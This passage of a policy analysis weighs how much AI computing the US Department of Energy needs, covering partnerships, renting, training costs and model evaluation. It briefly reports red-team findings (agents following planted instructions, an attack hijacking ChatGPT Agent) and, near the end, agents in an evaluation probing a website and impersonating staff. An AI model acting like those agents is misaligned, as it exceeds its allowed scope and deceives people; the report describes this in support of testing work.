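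The two papers agree that something has to change because double-precision speed can now limit simulations. It was reasonable to say that this speed hardly mattered when memory speed limited most simulations. But a B300's memory could supply data fast enough for the heat calculation to run at 4 teraflops, while the chip's native double-precision circuits reach only 1.3. Świrydowicz and colleagues project that about 50 of the 131 pieces of code they measured would run into the same kind of limit on Rubin, which has far higher double-precision speed than the B300 but also much faster memory.

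DOE is buying both kinds of chip. Discovery will use AMD's MI430X, which keeps fast native double precision. Mission will use Rubin, and NVIDIA says it will run classified applications for NNSA. Buying both seems sensible while the evidence on emulation is so limited. The argument that DOE's simulation machines do a different job is sound, and it has become stronger as chipmakers have given up double precision in AI chips. But it shows only that DOE shouldn't replace El Capitan with an AI cluster, which Gil doesn't propose. DOE could still have too little AI computing.

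### Sharing machines with companies

DOE has responded to that shortage with a partnership model, announced in October 2025, in which it and companies jointly invest in a machine and share its use. *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) says this would cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months". Lux was the first example, with AMD supplying the chips, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) the servers and Oracle the cloud infrastructure. A day later DOE announced the Argonne deal with Nvidia and Oracle, under which Oracle would also give researchers immediate use of AI machines elsewhere while it built Equinox and Solstice. DOE is buying Discovery outside the new model, from HPE through an ordinary competition.

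The terms are mostly secret. DOE didn't say how much of the $1 billion for Lux and Discovery is public money. The laboratories' spokespeople wouldn't say either (Zhang, 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*). The announcements don't specify who will own Lux, Equinox or Solstice. The phrase "shared computing power" suggests that the companies will get some of the machine time, but DOE hasn't published how the time will be divided.

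Glenn Lockwood is a supercomputing engineer who left a DOE laboratory for the AI industry. In *SC'25 recap*, his account of the field's main annual conference, Lockwood (2025) guesses that the deals will have cloud companies build and run commercial AI sites beside the laboratories. DOE would provide land, power and cooling in return for part of the computing. Earlier that year, DOE had offered companies 110 acres at Argonne, with up to a gigawatt of power, and 100 acres at Oak Ridge, with up to 800 megawatts. Lockwood says he is speculating, and that nobody he spoke to at the conference, from government or the cloud companies, really knew the terms. He expects such an arrangement to spread the costs around without lowering them.

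Sharing could be faster because a partnership can use chips already on sale, draw on a company's capital and skip competitive bidding. DOE normally asks for bids years ahead, often for chips that don't exist yet, and pays for engineering work and for adapting scientists' programs. It requested bids for Frontier in 2018, and the machine first appeared on the TOP500 in June 2022.

The results so far are mixed. DOE promised Lux for early 2026, but it went live in November, about a year after the announcement. That is still much faster than Frontier, though Lux is a much smaller machine, and one small machine isn't much evidence for "years to months". Equinox is still unconfirmed, and Solstice, which accounts for most of the promised capacity, has no date. Ordinary purchases also slip, as Doudna apparently has.

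### Paying more to get a machine sooner

A year before the partnerships, Lockwood responded publicly to DOE's plans for FASST in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or*. He was working at Microsoft, which rents out AI computing, and argued that DOE should drop much of the oversight and long review that come before a big purchase. He acknowledged that buying this way costs more per unit of performance. AI companies pay the extra because they expect to gain more from having the machine early, and he thought DOE would have to accept some of the same compromises.

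Frontier was his main example. If DOE had set a deadline of 2020, it would have got a smaller machine, but scientists could have used it for two years before Frontier arrived. If it had started buying in 2020 for delivery in 2022, it could have chosen from products that were nearly finished, with less risk of expensive changes. Microsoft took less than two years to make the same jump in computing power that took Oak Ridge four.

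ServeTheHome roughly estimated in 2024 that DOE's three largest machines cost under $2 billion together, perhaps a third of the cost of xAI's Colossus. DOE took five or six years to build them, while xAI was on course to install more chips than all three contain in about one year. That speed explains only part of Colossus's higher cost, because Nvidia's chips were also scarce and expensive at the time.

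Some of DOE's slowness has also helped the industry that now outpaces it. John D. Cook's blog points out that part of the software Colossus relies on came from Nvidia's work on a project for Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge machine. ServeTheHome credits DOE's contracts with helping make AMD the main alternative to Nvidia. If DOE only bought finished products, it would probably give up this role. Lockwood thinks DOE has largely lost the role anyway, since almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue in 2024 came from four customers who were each buying more than DOE could.

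Paying extra to get a machine sooner makes more sense for AI than for simulation. At the growth rates Pilz and colleagues found, the hardware cost of a given amount of AI computing falls by about a quarter each year, so a cluster that arrives three years late is worth less than half as much. Weapons codes change slowly, and a delay of a few years hurts that work less than a machine that can't run the codes well.

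Lockwood, who had moved to the data-storage company VAST Data by December 2025, was unhappy with the partnerships even though they resemble what he had asked for. He feared that money for the leadership computing facilities would gradually go to commercial AI sites instead. The budget shows no such shift so far, since the 2027 request would keep funding for ASCR's facilities almost level.

### Renting, and the trouble with it

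DOE can also rent computing without sharing a machine. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. At Stargate Abilene's price, the full $50 billion would pay for about 1.6 million H100e. Amazon will own the data centers and agencies will pay to use them, so the investment makes more computing available but doesn't give DOE more money to spend on it.

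Microsoft's $60 million for Genesis includes some free computing, but not much. Burt reported that $20 million of it is for engineering and other support, which leaves $40 million in computing credits. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, those credits would keep about 600 of them running for three years. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion to Genesis in all, and the contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. It isn't clear how much of that is computing, or what prices the companies used to value it.

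Leading AI companies rent computing power themselves, which is the best evidence that renting can work. Anthropic uses sites owned by Amazon and by SpaceXAI, one of its competitors, and OpenAI uses Oracle's site at Abilene. If companies can train some of the world's best models on rented machines, DOE doesn't need to own a cluster to do serious AI research. But these companies can sign large multiyear contracts, and owners want their business. DOE depends on annual appropriations, which makes it a less attractive tenant and leaves its projects more exposed if prices rise or a provider finds a better customer.

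Renting also suits some kinds of work better than others. Supercomputers make users wait in a queue, for minutes or days, and then give them a fixed set of chips. Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues argue in *AI Factories* (2025) that this can be fine for training a model but not for AI agents or for answering users' requests, where demand rises and falls. Cloud services handle those better, though with some loss of speed. Even some simulations could move to the cloud. The team that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, built a tsunami warning system whose largest calculation splits into 621 independent jobs of about an hour, each on 512 chips. Lockwood points out that several centers or cloud providers could share the jobs.

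Wherever the machines are, DOE has to compete for chips with companies that pay more. Nvidia had been shipping Blackwell chips in volume for most of a year when the first few appeared on the TOP500 in November 2025. Lockwood attributed the delay to scientific computing being "second in line" behind the AI companies. A partnership with Oracle or Nvidia might get DOE its chips sooner. The law might also help, because it lets the federal government have its orders filled first, as ServeTheHome noted.

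The secrecy is harder to excuse. A contract could guarantee DOE a fixed share of Solstice's hours, specify what happens if Oracle pulls out, and limit what the companies may learn from researchers' work. Perhaps the contracts do all of this. But until DOE publishes its share of the cost and of the machine time, outsiders can't calculate what it pays for an hour of computing or judge whether it should have bought a smaller machine of its own.

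## How much computing independent research and evaluation need

The number of AI computers DOE needs depends on what people will do with them, whether it owns, shares or rents them. Training a leading AI model takes more than 100,000 times as many chip-hours as running a large set of tests on a finished one. Training a model for a particular science or studying an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, also takes far fewer chip-hours than training a leading model.

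### Four tasks in chip-hours

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token (a piece of text about three quarters of a word long), a chip does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the chip also has to work out how to change each parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count toward the number of operations.

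The table assumes that an H100 can do 10^15 operations a second, its approximate peak in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that training uses 40% of that speed and that running a finished model uses 10%, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. All the figures are illustrative.

| Task | Example | Operations | H100-hours | Rent at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
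| Training a frontier model | One run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | 10^27 | 700 million | $1.7 billion |
| Training a scientific model | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^22 | 58,000 | $150,000 |
| Retraining an open-weight model | 100 billion active parameters, 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 400 | $1,000 |
| Evaluating a finished model | 10,000 test runs of 1 million tokens, 100 billion active parameters | 2 × 10^21 | 5,600 | $14,000 |

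In the last row, the test runs total 10^10 tokens, and each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. A hundred H100s would finish them in two and a half days.

### Training a frontier model

Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, according to Bhatia's *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces that number to Epoch AI's estimates. It exceeds the figure of about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, so Epoch's listing of Grok 4 as the largest known training run is out of date. The next table shows how long three well-known runs would take on machines of different sizes, if each machine did nothing else and never broke down.

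| Machine size | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | GPT-6 Astra (10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000 H100e (El Capitan) | 14 days | 330 days | 660 days |
| 250,000 H100e (Solstice, as planned) | 2 days | 58 days | 116 days |
| 1 million H100e (Stargate Abilene) | 15 hours | 14 days | 29 days |

El Capitan is too small for the two newer runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and still finish sooner.

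OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Solstice is due to have about as many, so DOE could in principle repeat the training run by giving one project the whole machine for about four months.

But Epoch AI has found that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run. If this other work took four times as much as the final run, the project would occupy Solstice for 19 months. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so the model would be well behind the leading ones by the time it was finished. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues found continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will cost $200 billion.

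The government would need a very large cluster to train its own frontier model, and would have to keep replacing it. Gil's goal of leading models built for science could require such a cluster, depending on whether he means models that lead in general ability or only in a particular field.

### Smaller models for science

DOE's existing machines can train large scientific models. Wang and colleagues trained a climate model with up to 113 billion parameters on Frontier (*ORBIT*, 2024). Hatanpää and colleagues trained weather models with up to 80 billion parameters on Aurora (*AERIS*, 2025). They sustained 10.2 exaflops in mixed precision on about 10,000 nodes, nearly the whole machine. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's training run would take about three years.

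Argonne is also using Aurora for AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science. One of its early models is roughly the size of the model in the second row of the first table, which a machine like El Capitan could train in less than an hour and a half.

Frontier can also train much larger language models, at least for short periods. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash et al., 2023) reports speed tests, rather than complete training runs, of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of the machine's 37,632 chips. The model reached 32% of peak speed, and a 22-billion-parameter model reached 38%. These results suggest that the 40% in the tables is slightly high for DOE's AMD machines.

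Most scientific teams lack time on the machines. INCITE distributes about 60% of the time on the leadership computers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Applicants have to pass a scientific review and show the computing centers that their programs can use the machine well. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which supports work tied to DOE's missions, distributes a smaller share. In their 2025 rounds, INCITE turned down at least two thirds of the hours applicants requested, and ALCC turned down at least four fifths. The share of projects rejected could be quite different, because reviewers can trim a request instead of refusing it.

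A team that won 500,000 node-hours on Frontier, about 0.6% of the machine's annual supply, could perform roughly 10^24 operations at 35% of peak speed. That is enough for a dozen training runs the size of the early AuroraGPT model, but only a thousandth of the computing used in GPT-6 Astra's run.

Researchers who rely on their own universities have much less computing power. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 leading institutions and found that university computing capacity was growing by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at the national laboratories and 78% in industry. One of the larger university projects they describe is a $45 million system at Texas A&M with 760 Nvidia chips.

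*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed academics about their computing. Of the 50 researchers who answered, two thirds rated their satisfaction with it at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth could use H100s. The sample is small and two years old, so the exact shares don't mean much now. The paper also shows that careful engineering can reduce the computing needed for training. It describes a way to train a model with a billion parameters on 4 chips in 18 days, when the original developers had used 64 chips for 3 days.

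Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin, should ease the shortage. It opened to early users in November 2026 with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*), and NSF calls it its biggest investment in computing infrastructure so far. It scored 132 petaflops on the TOP500 test, ranking 24th in the world and first among American academic machines. The university also advertises 20 exaflops of 16-bit AI performance, or 5 petaflops per chip, which probably includes sparsity. Without sparsity, Horizon provides about 10,000 H100e, or 1% of Stargate Abilene's capacity.

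Horizon could do the early AuroraGPT run in about six hours, or about 1,500 times in a year if it did nothing else. Real projects also need many trial runs, and Horizon's users will want it for research on earthquakes, storms and particle physics too. But for models of this size, researchers would gain more from several machines like Horizon than from one that could compete with Abilene.

### Studying open-weight models

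With an open-weight model, researchers can examine the calculations inside it, remove its safeguards or retrain it without asking the developer. The main hardware requirement is memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a team needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. Many university groups can't get that much hardware, but DOE easily can.

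This research is limited by its reliance on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. In October 2026 the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A finding about how an open-weight model behaves may therefore not hold for the newest systems, which evaluators most want to understand. More public computing wouldn't fix this unless a company also handed over its model or the government trained one of its own.

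### Testing a company's finished model

Published evaluations offer little support for the idea behind FASST that the government needs very large machines of its own to judge AI systems.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the government's main point of contact with companies for testing their models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. Because the weights were public, CAISI could download the models and run them itself. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The evaluation doesn't seem to have been limited by a lack of access or computing.

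CAISI depends on developers for access to closed models. OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an outsider control the computer that the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A bigger computer would hardly have helped CAISI, which needed access before many users were exposed and people who knew how to chain attacks together.

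NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear risk depended even more on people, because Anthropic had plenty of chips but no staff who were allowed to know which answers were dangerous. In 2024, NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude on classified systems to find out whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that separates dangerous conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. In a preliminary test on about 300 artificial prompts, the filter caught nearly 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025).

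Companies gave outside evaluators considerably more access in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

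These agreements set out who may see what and who may publish it, and a government cluster wouldn't change that. Six people is also a small number for a company that, by Epoch's estimate, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. The company can decline to renew the agreements, though, which advocates of public computing would recognise as a weakness.

Some useful tests need no special access. In November, the nonprofit Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

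### When evaluation needs a large machine

The 5,600 H100-hours in the first table could be far too low for future tests. An AI agent working on a hard task for days may use 100 million tokens instead of one million, and a leading model might have a trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion. Together, these changes would multiply the computing needed by 1,000. The 10,000 test runs would then take 5.6 million H100-hours, or about 7,700 H100s for a month, which would cost $14 million to rent.

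Evaluators can't simply avoid this by running shorter tests. A model that fails to break into a network when given few tokens might succeed with more, so a short test could make it look safer than it is. Heavy use is also becoming normal. Epoch reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. But the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so the same test should get cheaper.

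Secrecy can also require a separate machine. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's servers gives the company a chance to see them, which is unacceptable if they contain weapons secrets. The government then needs a computer that it controls and a company willing to install its model there. The computer can be fairly small. In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models were installed on Venado, a Los Alamos machine with about 2,500 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100, and the laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network. The models were meant to help weapons scientists with research, but the same arrangement would work for testing. Even a model with five trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, would fit in the memory of about 40 of El Capitan's chips, though serving many users or running long tests would take more chips.

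AI agents being tested can also act outside the test environment. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff members, though they reached no private data. An isolated machine, whether government or commercial, would make such accidents less likely.

Retraining experiments are the best argument for a very large public machine. To find out whether a model would still be dangerous if its developer had left certain material out of the training data, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one with the material and one without. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, removing text that could help someone make biological weapons. Filtering held up much better than ordinary safeguards against later attempts to teach the models the missing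 knowledge. Each full run used about 550 billion tokens, or about 16,000 H100-hours under the assumptions above.

This does not show whether the method works as well on a model that costs hundreds of times more to train. Testing that with two training runs the size of GPT-4's would take four weeks on El Capitan or about five days on Solstice, and renting the computing power would cost more than $70 million. A company could run the experiment more easily but might not want to publish a result that made its product look unsafe.

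DOE's usual way of awarding computing time would suit that experiment better than urgent tests. INCITE applicants wait about six months after the deadline for their time to start, so an evaluator with only a few weeks to test a model before its release would need hours that DOE had already set aside.
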